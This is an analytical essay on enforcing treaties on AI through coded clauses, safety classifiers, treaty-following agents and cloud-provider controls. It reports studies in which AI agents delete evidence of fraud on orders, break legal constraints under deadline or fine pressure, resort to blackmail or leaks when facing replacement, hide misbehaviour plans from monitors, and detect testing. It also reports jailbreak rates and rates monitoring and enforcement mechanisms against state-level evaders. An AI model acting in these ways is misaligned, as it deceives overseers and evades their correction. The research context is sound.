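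In the tie example, the code ordered everyone to leave. The model had written four tests, but three of them involved people who should leave, so the results looked good. The code wrongly ordered the fourth person, who wore a tie and was not blond, to leave too.

Another sentence required a secretary to write down any action the manager was obliged to perform. Even after three rounds of correction, the code did not check whether the person was a manager. The model's comment on one test gave the expected result as no obligation, because "Dave is not a manager", but the code produced one anyway.

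The most impressive translation was of a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The model connected the rule to live orbital data but used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away.

The remaining sentence, "Every man is obliged to run", worked, but the code assumed the subject was a man without checking. If the law later changed its definition of "man", a programmer would have to edit every rule that used the word.

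The test used four sentences, one session and one judge, which is too little to establish an error rate, and the model is almost three years old. Wiles expects newer models to translate better. His point about the kind of error is more lasting. A program that calls an invented function crashes, so the mistake is noticed, whereas these programs ran smoothly and imposed the wrong duty. Software can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone still has to confirm that the specification means the same as the English. Rival governments might do this better than a lone author, since each would have a reason to look for mistakes that favoured the other.

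### Filtering a billion requests

A classifier can apply a term like "substantial help" without a logical definition of it, but it makes statistical errors. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, 1,000 of which seek forbidden help with biological weapons. Its classifier catches 99 percent of these and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest. Each day it stops 990 forbidden requests, misses 10 and blocks about a million lawful ones, so about one in a thousand blocked requests is forbidden.

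This follows from the rarity of forbidden requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an identity, published by Chouldechova in 2017, that holds for any classifier:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of all requests that are forbidden, which is one in a million in the example. FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of lawful requests that the filter blocks, and FNR (the false-negative rate) is the share of forbidden requests that it misses. PPV (the positive predictive value) is the share of blocked requests that are forbidden. If the treaty's drafters wanted half of all blocked requests to be forbidden, FPR would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the rate assumed above.

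Real filters come close to the assumed rate. Anthropic screens traffic with "constitutional classifiers", which it trains on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation made its model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic for a later system. At a billion requests a day, those rates would mean 3.8 million and 500,000 wrongful refusals.

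The share of forbidden requests that these filters catch is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the forbidden requests in real traffic. Companies instead test the filters with simulated attacks. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, so it stopped about 95 percent of those that would otherwise have worked. In tests of the later system, Anthropic recorded one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. A government's own specialists could spend longer looking for vulnerabilities and would have no reason to report them.

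The average error rate also doesn't show that some users are wrongly refused more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, found that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, which is written for specialists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors. Still, a vaccine researcher is much more likely to be wrongly refused than someone asking for a recipe, and a country with a large pharmaceutical industry would lose more from the treaty than one without.

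With its most capable models, Anthropic has accepted more errors in return for more safety. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others. In biology, the filter diverted almost all queries to a less capable model. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules and cut these diversions by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but the filter still diverted work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The safeguards on its successor, released in September, made fewer such errors than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says they were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

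Anthropic could adjust this balance on its own within weeks. States would have to agree on it, and naming a score would not be enough, because models respond very differently to the same material. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76 percent of the toxins and 7 percent of the harmless sequences. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 83 and 38 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the sequences. If a treaty merely required models to "refuse dangerous biological requests", three companies whose models differed this much could all say that they had a policy.

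People could review blocked requests before the refusal became final, but the AI filter in the example would require about a million reviews a day. At one minute each, these would occupy about 2,100 people working eight-hour days, and nearly all the text they read would be lawful and private. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes a similar calculation for the EU's screening of air passengers. If the system wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of passengers, the rate the study estimates they would regard as justifiable, officials would need to carry out about 140,000 manual checks a day.

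States might still accept these wrongful refusals. One per thousand requests is a small burden if the ban helps to prevent an epidemic, especially if a weaker model answers the user instead. However, a blocked request would be almost worthless as evidence against another state, since 999 in 1,000 blocked requests would be innocent. A filter that misses 1 percent of forbidden requests also gives little protection against someone who can rephrase the same question a hundred times.

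### Ambiguity, translation and outdated rules

Some legal ambiguity is accidental. Wiles mentions an overtime law in the US state of Maine. A missing comma in the law decided an appeal, and a dairy paid its drivers $5 million to settle. Writing the law as code would probably have exposed the ambiguity, because a programmer has to choose one reading.

Treaty negotiators often leave a term vague on purpose. Two parties that cannot agree on whether translating a record counts as "processing" it can still sign a treaty that uses the word and leave the dispute for later. Words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to formalise because, as Wiles says, they are meant to be. When software enforces the treaty, the negotiators must settle such questions before the code can run, which might produce a better treaty or no treaty at all. If they overlook a question, whoever writes the code, perhaps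 an employee of one of the parties, settles it for them.

Many treaties also exist in several languages, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties each authenticated version has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise. These versions do not always match. The English text of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lets the court indicate provisional measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether such measures were binding. In 2001, in the *LaGrand* case between Germany and the United States, the court compared the two versions in light of the Statute's purpose and decided that the measures were binding. A programmer working from the English text in 1990 might have written code that only warned a state about a prohibited action, while one working from the French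 text might have written code that blocked it. Code is in effect another version of the treaty, so the parties would have to say whether it has the same authority as the others.

A correct translation can also go out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes official services from which software can download the law in force on a given date. Australia has one for its federal legislation. Software can download an amended text only after the register publishes it, which can be after the amendment takes effect. Most registers also send no machine-readable notice of a change. Until the program receives the new text, it keeps applying the old law.

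The meaning of an obligation can change even if its wording doesn't. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic considers one that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new then, but every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output scores zero. What counts as "substantial help" with a biological weapon would also change as other tools improved, so a fixed threshold would gradually block the wrong requests.

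### Coding a narrow core

A treaty can put only some of its obligations into code. Wiles argues for formalising only law that can be formalised and should run automatically. He includes tax, data protection and the operation of machines, but excludes constitutional interpretation. The remaining clauses would work as treaty clauses do now, through officials, inspectors and courts.

Blycha and colleagues have worked out this approach in most detail. Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is for contracts between organisations that use AI agents. Each agent has an entry in a public register that links it to a legally responsible person or company. Before the agent takes an action covered by the contract, a separate program checks the action against the contract's clauses. The program then allows the action, denies it, refers it to a responsible person or forwards it to a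 central system that holds more information.

Drafters can attach a narrow coded clause to a broad clause in ordinary language, and the two need not mean the same thing. In the paper's example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must act "as a good agent". The attached code requires it to check in for instructions five times every 24 hours and to buy nothing if nobody answers. An agent that follows these rules may proceed, and a person or a court can decide later whether it was a good agent. The contract can also appoint a human or an AI model to judge, before the agent acts, whether the act would satisfy the broad clause. If the parties later dispute their rights, the ordinary language prevails unless they have agreed otherwise.

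This avoids defining "good agent" in code only because it enforces something else. Blycha and colleagues list the kinds of obligation that suit automatic enforcement: numerical thresholds, limits on scope, expiry dates, access permissions and spending ceilings. Obligations that depend on whether a statement was misleading or a judgement was reasonable stay in ordinary language.

AULA works best when all parties run compatible checking engines with the same version of the shared clauses. When they don't, the natural-language terms govern, and the system compares the parties' records after an action has been taken. This fallback is sensible between companies, but it would let a state turn a runtime-enforced agreement back into a written treaty, with somewhat better records, by not running the engine.

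AULA has no field results yet, and its designers list empirical testing and a formal analysis of possible attacks as remaining work. As related evidence, they cite work by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, who placed a fixed layer of rules around ten AI models. The gap between the models' highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. Such a layer could make a shared standard more uniform across companies. However, language models drafted the test questions, and consistent refusals are not necessarily correct.

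For the residency clause, the coded core could cover every labelled record, and auditors would look for unlabelled ones. Premise 1 would then hold for most of the obligation. For the export condition, premise 1 holds to the extent that licences and ownership records are accurate. For the safety standard, states could agree to block a fixed list of dangerous biological sequences, which a simple detector can recognise, and leave other requests to each company's classifiers and to national law. That core would be precise but cover few cases, and a capable weapons designer would try to avoid the listed sequences.

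States could enlarge the core by having people establish the missing facts in advance. Anthropic already does this when it vets life scientists and gives those who pass access to a model with looser safeguards. The program can then check a credential instead of inferring a user's purpose from the text. Across borders, however, A would have to accept credentials issued by B, and a government that wanted a biological weapon could issue them to its own weapons scientists.

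## AI agents that interpret the treaty themselves

Coding a treaty clause by clause leaves out most of its standards, but a capable AI agent might make the code unnecessary. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, describes a scheme in which a state's agents read the treaty in ordinary language and refuse any instruction that would breach it. Premise 1 then requires only a text that the agents can interpret correctly. But the other states have to rely on the agents' legal judgement, and on the agents acting on it when an official wants something else.

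### From law-following to treaty-following AI

The proposal adapts an idea from domestic law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that people use computers to break the law and that expert-level AI agents could do the same. They want agents to be loyal to their principal (whoever instructs them) but to refuse to break the law on the principal's behalf. An earlier series of blog posts, also called *Law-Following AI*, included one titled "Lawless AI Agents Undermine Stabilizing Agreements", which is close to the later argument about treaties. The first post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines the relevant laws as "some defined set of human-originating rules", and a treaty fits that definition.

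O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines this idea critically in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and finds an analogue in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. In treaty-following AI, the treaty binds only the states and gives the agent no legal duties. Its text constrains the agent in the way that a company's written "constitution" constrains a commercial model.

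The scheme has two parts. The treaty-following agent consists of a model and its tools. The "AI-guiding treaty" is the text that the agent must not breach, together with any institutions that support it. The text could look like any other treaty, or it could be much longer, because agents can search long documents quickly. States could write separate obligations for individual military bases or undersea cables, and rules that apply only if a particular technology appears. But diplomats might not have the time or interest to negotiate such a text. The text also need not be legally binding, since governments could sign a political declaration and have their agents treat it as law.

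The article focuses on agents that governments deploy. It describes the agents of its time as too brittle and unreliable for the scheme, and was written with more capable successors in mind.

### An export request in the decision loop

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In the simplest version of the proposal, the agent uses these steps to check each goal and action against the treaty. Suppose A and B have adopted the export condition by treaty. Neither may supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies "headquartered in a listed country" without a licence. B's government runs a data centre, and an official tells its agent to rent 8 million units to a company registered in a third country. According to records, a parent company in a listed country owns 45 percent of the customer and appoints its chief executive.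 Another subsidiary of that parent already rents 6 million units.

1. The agent looks for treaty issues. Renting out computing is lawful in itself, but the foreign parent might bring the customer within the limit.
2. It finds the relevant provision, which is the limit and the phrase "headquartered in a listed country".
3. It ranks the plausible interpretations. On a narrow reading, only the customer's own address counts. On a broad reading, the phrase includes companies that a parent in a listed country controls, and the two rentals add up to 14 million units. The agent gives the broad reading a probability of 70 percent, because under the narrow one any company could avoid the limit by opening a subsidiary abroad.
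4. It compares the risk of a breach with the level that the treaty accepts, say 10 percent. The agent is 90 percent sure that the ownership records are correct, so the risk is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent.
5. It refuses. It also suggests renting out 6 million units, which would keep the total at the limit, or applying for a licence.

A program that checked only the customer's address would have approved the request. The agent does better because it can consider the limit's purpose, but it depends on the same uncertain facts about ownership. Suppose the official replies that the parent sold its shares last week. If the agent becomes 95 percent sure of this, the risk falls to 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percent, and the rental goes ahead. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that training on human approval encourages models to agree with their users, so an agent might assume unlikely facts that favour its own government.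 The parties would need a source of facts that the official giving the order does not control, such as a shared register of company ownership.

Small accepted risks also add up. According to the article, each agent would make tens or hundreds of thousands of legal decisions a year. If 1,000 of them each carried a 9 percent risk of breach, about 90 would be breaches even if the agent estimated every risk perfectly. A lower risk limit would prevent some of these breaches but block more lawful requests.

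Legal analysis also takes computing time, and fully analysing every action could make the agents too expensive to use. The article suggests that agents could rely on quick judgement in routine cases, as people do, or reuse stored analyses of similar cases. Either approach saves money but makes an agent more likely to overlook an unusual problem.

### Inspection and deniable breaches

The proposal is meant to reduce the need for intrusive inspection. Under an ordinary treaty, A would want to know what B's officials had told their agents to do, and the answer could reveal military plans. If B's agents refused forbidden orders no matter who gave them, A would not need to see the orders. A would still need to verify that B was running only the agreed agents, which is a separate problem. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the scheme helps if examining an agent reveals less than examining its work. This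 is plausible for a commercial model that both governments already use, but less so for a military agent whose abilities are secret.

The other main benefit concerns what the article calls AI "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. Such an agent might breach a treaty without orders because it calculated that its government would gain. Other states could not distinguish this from a breach the government intended, so even an honest government would struggle to make credible promises. The article argues that henchmen would also lack many of the restraints on human officials, such as moral objections and the fear of prosecution, and would be less likely to leak. It cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

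*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested this kind of loyalty by having a chief executive order an agent to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime. Each model received the order ten times, and most usually obeyed. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok 4 refused half the time. Two older Claude models always refused, and one of them, Sonnet 4, sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. Lawless loyalty therefore depends on the model, and some agents might leak more readily than an official would. A government might accept an agent that refuses an order but would probably not want one that reports the order to a foreign inspector.

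Treaty-following agents would make breaches harder to deny only if they rarely made mistakes. A breach by agents that never made mistakes would be strong evidence of tampering. But if they made mistakes every week, a government could order a breach and blame a malfunction, just as it could with agents that obey orders to break the treaty.

### Skill at legal reasoning

The best-known test of AI in international law took place at the Jessup, a moot court competition in which students argue a fictional case before the International Court of Justice. ILSA, the student association that runs the competition, brought in the researchers Damien Charlotin and Niccolò Ridi, according to its 2025 announcement, *From Bench Briefs to Bots*. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o write ten complete memorials, or written pleadings, with little human help. Judges marked them among the students' work without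 knowing which were which. Charlotin and Ridi (2025) report in *GenAI as an International Lawyer* that the AI memorials earned average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but that the judges also found factual errors, invented citations and superficial analysis.

Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But because a memorial argues for one side, even high marks would show only that a model can make a persuasive case for its client. That skill would be just as useful to an agent willing to break the treaty for its client. A treaty-following agent needs to recognise when its client is wrong.

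In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) examined how models reach legal conclusions by questioning ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding. To show that such a rule exists, a lawyer needs evidence of what states do and of their belief that the law requires it. ChatGPT explained this method correctly, and many of its conclusions were sound. For instance, it said that custom prohibits torture but not yet the death penalty.

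ChatGPT's evidence was much worse. It listed ten countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, as accepting a rule on when states are responsible for armed groups and other private actors. When asked for sources, it gave one link for all ten, to a report on violence against gay and transgender people in Africa. It also listed Australia among the states that had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles but, when questioned, replied that it had no evidence of an objection. Deeks and Hollis conclude that the model was imitating legal analysis without examining what states had done.

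The 2024 models were tested on customary international law, which is harder to document than a treaty. An agent with the treaty text and an official archive in front of it would have less need to invent sources. Even so, an agent's written reasoning might not be what produced its answer. Research cited in *Treaty-Following AI* found that biased prompts could change a model's answer while its explanation gave other reasons. When researchers penalised models for writing down plans to misbehave, the models learned to leave the plans out and misbehave anyway. In some difficult problems, a false step prevents the model from reaching a solution, which favours honest reasoning. This protection is weaker in law, where a convenient false premise often makes a conclusion easier to reach.

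States might accept an agent without knowing how it reasons. They could test it on many cases until all parties accepted its answers, much as people trust a judge who rules consistently. But states can assume that judges understand legal concepts in much the same way as treaty drafters, whereas a model might give the answers drafters expect on every test case and a different kind of answer on a new one. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently once it is in use.

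### Obeying the law under pressure

An AI agent that knows the law may still break it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents had to meet performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Violation rates across twelve models ranged from 0 to 62.8 percent, and most models had rates of at least 25 percent. Some later judged their own conduct unethical. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) suggests that one reason for such results is that agents are rewarded for finishing a task whether or not they follow the rules.

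The failures can be more mundane. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked agents to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and the agents could check which by opening a file attached to each picture. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, eleven models chose a copyrighted picture in 38 to 50 percent of runs, about as often as the human participants or somewhat more. When the instructions included respecting copyright, the rate fell to between 0 and 7 percent for humans, but only to between 10 and 25 percent for agents.

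Hui and colleagues then examined 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45 percent, the agent had never opened the file with the copyright notice. In another 25 percent, it had read the notice but used the picture anyway, for example because it assumed the user had already bought the rights. Only about 10 percent involved an agent that recognised the legal risk but put the user's wishes first. Most of these agents would therefore have failed at the start of the decision loop, before they had to interpret any rule. A mandatory check by ordinary software could prevent many such failures, which is a reason to combine treaty-following agents with coded rules.

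*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested models under more direct pressure. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time and the other two usually did.

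Adding a $2,400 fine and a low chance of an audit made some models less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent, then returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and an audit likely. Five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

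Treaties often state the consequences of a breach. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that agents ask whether an action is lawful, rather than weigh the consequences for their government if it is not. Drafters might therefore keep the penalties out of the text that agents read. The accepted level of legal risk is harder to leave out, and it could encourage the same kind of calculation.

Deadlines had the largest effect. With a mildly worded rule and a small fine, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time once an employee said the purchase was urgent. An explicit order to obey all laws whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5, and the next best reached 45 percent. Each combination of conditions had at most 25 trials, so the figures are rough, but the drop was too large and widespread to be chance. Governments often act under time pressure, especially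 in the crises when treaties matter most. More encouragingly, the models mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of their violations, so someone reading their explanations would have found most of them.

In these experiments the rule was in the prompt, but developers could instead train an agent to obey the treaty. It is not clear from existing training methods how to do this. Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models complied. Models trained mainly to carry out tasks as agents were among both the most and the least compliant, as were models that their developers described as safety-aligned assistants.

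An agent can violate even a direct prohibition when it conflicts with the agent's goal. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change to their assigned goal, often despite explicit orders not to. The article concludes that the scheme depends on further research into more durable controls on behaviour. A government that wanted its agent to breach a treaty could also retrain it.

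### Treaty interpretation and rival readings

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties, the parties' practice in applying the treaty and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear or the result absurd, they may consult the negotiating records. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts that its rules of interpretation reflect customary international law. The rules do not require the interpreter to be human. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an agent may therefore use them to guide its own conduct, although its interpretation would not bind anyone else.

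Finding the material could be harder than reading it, because negotiating records are often scattered or closed to the public. Evidence of state practice, which the chatbots in Deeks and Hollis's study handled badly, can also be manipulated. Deeks and Hollis warn that governments could fill the Internet with their preferred interpretations to influence what models learn. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, was already publishing up to 10,000 articles a day in 2025, probably with this aim. In one set of tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. The parties could restrict an agent to an archive they had all authenticated, but they would then have to agree on what went into it.

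Two agents may reach different conclusions even from the same documents. In the export example, A's agent might adopt the broad reading of "headquartered" and B's the narrow one. Government lawyers often choose a defensible interpretation that suits their own side, even if a neutral judge would prefer another. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states will want something similar from their agents and suggests that parties might tolerate small differences. The difference in the export example would not be small, because B could rent out computing that A had to refuse, and both could say that their agents followed the treaty.

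The parties could reduce such conflicts by defining "headquartered" in the treaty, since the Vienna Convention allows them to give a term a special meaning. They could also tell each agent to follow the others' decisions. According to the article, the large record of agents' decisions could make interpretation more stable. But a state with many more agents would produce many more precedents. If B's agents made 100,000 lenient decisions while A's made 5,000 strict ones, the shared meaning might shift toward B's reading.

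A tribunal would avoid this problem. It could settle questions before they arose in a real case, such as whether a 45 percent shareholding amounts to control, and every agent would apply the ruling. This would also give the tribunal unusual power, because treaty-following agents would put its judgments into effect at once, whereas governments can delay or ignore judgments they dislike.

### Responsibility for an agent's acts

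If an agent breaches the treaty anyway, A will want to hold B responsible. The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments widely accept the articles as a statement of customary international law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for its own organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and for private actors that it instructs, directs or controls. It is responsible whether or not it intended the breach.

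The commission's commentary says that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", and some lawyers conclude that current law does not cover the acts of an autonomous system. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the requirement is met if there is a human action somewhere in the chain, and that there is one because someone has to deploy and instruct the agent. It also argues that the agent is under the state's "effective control", because the state supplies its computing power and can switch it off.

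This is hard to reconcile with the fear that agents might act lawlessly. The article responds that governments control a militia by threatening to withdraw support, but can stop an AI system directly while it is running. That is true if someone notices in time, which may not happen when an agent completes a transaction in seconds.

A treaty clause could settle most of the matter by making each party responsible for every AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control. Without such a clause, a sophisticated agent might conclude that it is free to act because the treaty binds only states and it is neither a state nor a state organ. Granting agents legal personality under international law would instead let B blame the agent and present itself as uninvolved.

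However, the wording of a clause cannot establish who violated it. A will notice if B's agents miss a required monthly technology transfer. But if those agents are forbidden to attack A's power grid and the grid fails, A may not be able to tell whether an AI agent was involved, or whose it was.

### Work sent to agents outside the agreement

An official whose agent refuses an order can try another agent. In the export example, B's official could ask the defence ministry to rent out the same 8 million units through an agent that the treaty does not cover. B would still be responsible, because the ministry is an organ of the state. But nothing would block the rental, and A would have to discover it and respond, as under a written treaty. Premise 2, that all covered inference passes through the constraint, would be false.

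*Treaty-Following AI* discusses extending the obligation to all of a state's agents, or to every agent operating from its territory. Covering the whole government would include the defence ministry but not private contractors. Covering the whole territory would require national laws for companies and give the other parties far more systems to check. It would also extend the agreement to intelligence agencies and the armed forces, which governments are least willing to open to foreign scrutiny.

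Officials could also split a rental among agents that the treaty does cover. One agent might rent 4 million units to the customer and another the rest, each unaware of the other and of the 6 million already rented. Each rental would be lawful on the facts its agent had, but together they would exceed the limit. A shared record of rentals would help if every department had to use it. Officials could still avoid the agents by signing the contract by hand.

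## Constraints that AI providers can run today, and whom they bind

B's official could get around a treaty-following agent by giving the work to another agent or doing it by hand. Premise 2 assumes that all covered inference passes through some point, and a constraint there would close most of these routes. The best candidates today are the platforms of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which already meter, check and sometimes refuse requests from customers in many countries. The companies built these controls to bill customers, prevent abuse and ration computing power. A treaty could use them too, but only for inference that runs on those platforms.

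### Six controls on one request

Suppose a biotechnology company in B builds an agent that plans experiments and orders the DNA for them. The agent relies on a model that a provider in A hosts. A and B have agreed to the ban on help with biological weapons, and the provider can use six kinds of control to enforce it.

Access control determines who can use a model. The provider identifies the company's account and decides which models to open to it. Google, for example, makes customers go through a separate consent procedure before they use certain advanced models. Ordinary commercial tiers screen customers less strictly. OpenAI's tiers depend on how much a customer has paid, from $5 for the lowest paid tier to $1,000 for the highest, and a weapons programme could afford either.

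A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period, or how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it can use. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier allowed 4,000. Such a cap can enforce nearly all of the export condition, which restricts how much computing a customer receives. It does much less to enforce the safety standard, because someone limited to 50 requests a minute could still rephrase a forbidden question a hundred times in two minutes.

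An output filter inspects the request, the answer or both and withholds whatever breaks the rules, subject to the errors that any classifier makes.

The agent also acts by calling tools, such as an ordering system. A policy-as-code gate compares each proposed action with written permissions. The company's policy might allow ten orders a week from approved suppliers and require a person's approval for anything on a list of dangerous sequences. The model can still propose a forbidden order, but the gate blocks it.

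An agent that writes and runs its own programs might bypass the gate by having a program contact a supplier directly. A sandbox prevents this by running the agent's programs in an isolated environment with no connection to the supplier.

If the company keeps trying to break the rules, the provider can suspend its account. Anthropic's usage policy allows Anthropic to slow, suspend or close an account.

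### Who can switch a control off

Retraining can remove refusals from a model's weights (its parameters), but it can't remove controls outside the weights. Ansari separates outside controls in the serving software from those on the platform because different people can change each kind.

Gates and sandboxes are usually part of the serving software. They still apply to a retrained model, unless the person who retrained it also runs that software. Account checks, rate limits, separate filters and suspension are part of the platform, and only its operator, or someone who has broken into it, can turn them off.

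The biotechnology company has considerable control over its agent because providers define the format in which a model proposes an action, but the customer's own software usually carries the action out. In Ansari's assessment, OpenAI was the only one of four providers with a strong ready-made sandbox, and the others mostly gave customers guidance on building one. A gate that the company runs itself protects it from its agent but does not protect anyone else from the company.

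Providers also mean different things by "output filter". Amazon sells one that customers configure. Anthropic applies its own on its servers. Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm and adds some filters they cannot change. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers have to call separately. If a treaty only required providers to make a filter available, no one would be in breach when a developer never called OpenAI's service.

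Some requests pass through two companies' controls. When Google hosts Anthropic's models, it scans customers' images for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to any filtering by Anthropic. For certain advanced models, Google also logs prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of the developer's own practice. A government could use this arrangement to regulate a foreign developer's model through a cloud platform in its own territory.

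### Twenty mechanisms, most of them already on sale

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, is the fullest survey of such controls. Ansari began with 27 candidates, kept those supported by academic research and provider evidence, and merged any that overlapped. Of the remaining 20, six monitor inference, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits on it. The provider evidence is documentation from Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, mostly as it stood in May 2026.

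In the table, "in production" means that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology commercially, not that the technology would satisfy a regulator or a rival state. The next two columns rate each mechanism against a user with few resources and a deployer with the resources of a state. The last column gives each mechanism's role in an agreement between states.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a weak user | Against a state-level deployer | Role in a treaty |
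|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | | | |
| Counting the tokens in each request | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Supporting |
| Classifying work by which parts of a model activate | 2–3 years | Partial | Inadequate | Irrelevant |
| Counting reasoning and cached tokens separately | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Supporting |
| Recording which region served a request | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Central |
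| Identifying customers and tracing requests | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Supporting |
| Metering power and cost per request | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate | Irrelevant |
| **Verification** | | | | |
| Attesting that a known model ran in protected hardware | 2–3 years | Not applicable | Partial | Central |
| Proving mathematically that a model produced an output | 5–10 years | Not applicable | Inadequate | Supporting |
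| Attaching a hardware-backed certificate to each output | 5–10 years | Not applicable | Inadequate | Supporting |
| Signing tool calls and reasoning records | In production | Adequate | Partial | Central |
| Reporting tests of a model's capabilities | In production | Not applicable | Inadequate | Central |
| Logging retrieved documents and citations | In production | Partial | Inadequate | Supporting |
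| Exposing the chain of thought | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Supporting |
| **Enforcement** | | | | |
| Access control | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Supporting |
| Output filters | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Supporting |
| Geographic restriction | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Central |
| Rate limits | In production | Adequate | Partial | Supporting |
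| Policy-as-code gates | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Irrelevant |
| Sandboxes | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Irrelevant |
| Suspension | In production | Adequate | Inadequate | Supporting |

Fifteen of the twenty are in production, including all seven enforcement mechanisms. Three of the other five are cryptographic methods that would let an outsider check a provider's claims without trusting the provider. These methods matter a great deal to a rival government, though little to a company that trusts its own servers.

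### Twelve kinds of adversary

The full study rates each of twenty mechanisms against twelve adversaries, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner). The following table shows how many mechanisms Ansari rates adequate against each adversary.

| Capability | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
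| Medium | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| High (state-level) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The numbers for developers and fine-tuners are low partly because many of the mechanisms do not apply to them. A rate limit, for instance, does not constrain someone changing a model's parameters before anyone uses it.

Providers expected the adversary to be a user, and thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a weak one. Only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources, such as an intelligence service that rents a model through a front company. Two of those three count tokens and the third signs records, so none of them would stop a forbidden request. Most of the enforcement mechanisms offer partial protection.

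The deployer is the role that matters most for a treaty. All seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate against a weak deployer, such as a small company that serves customers from a commercial platform. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state-level deployer, and seventeen are inadequate. This is mainly because a state can run the model on its own servers, where the platform's filters, quotas and account checks do not exist.

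Ansari gives partial credit to attestation, signing and rate limits. A deployer cannot easily forge a cryptographic signature, although a state might steal the signing keys or compromise the hardware. Ansari credits rate limits because a deployer operating at commercial scale would still have to go through a platform. That reason is weak between states, since an army running a model for its own officers does not need commercial customers.

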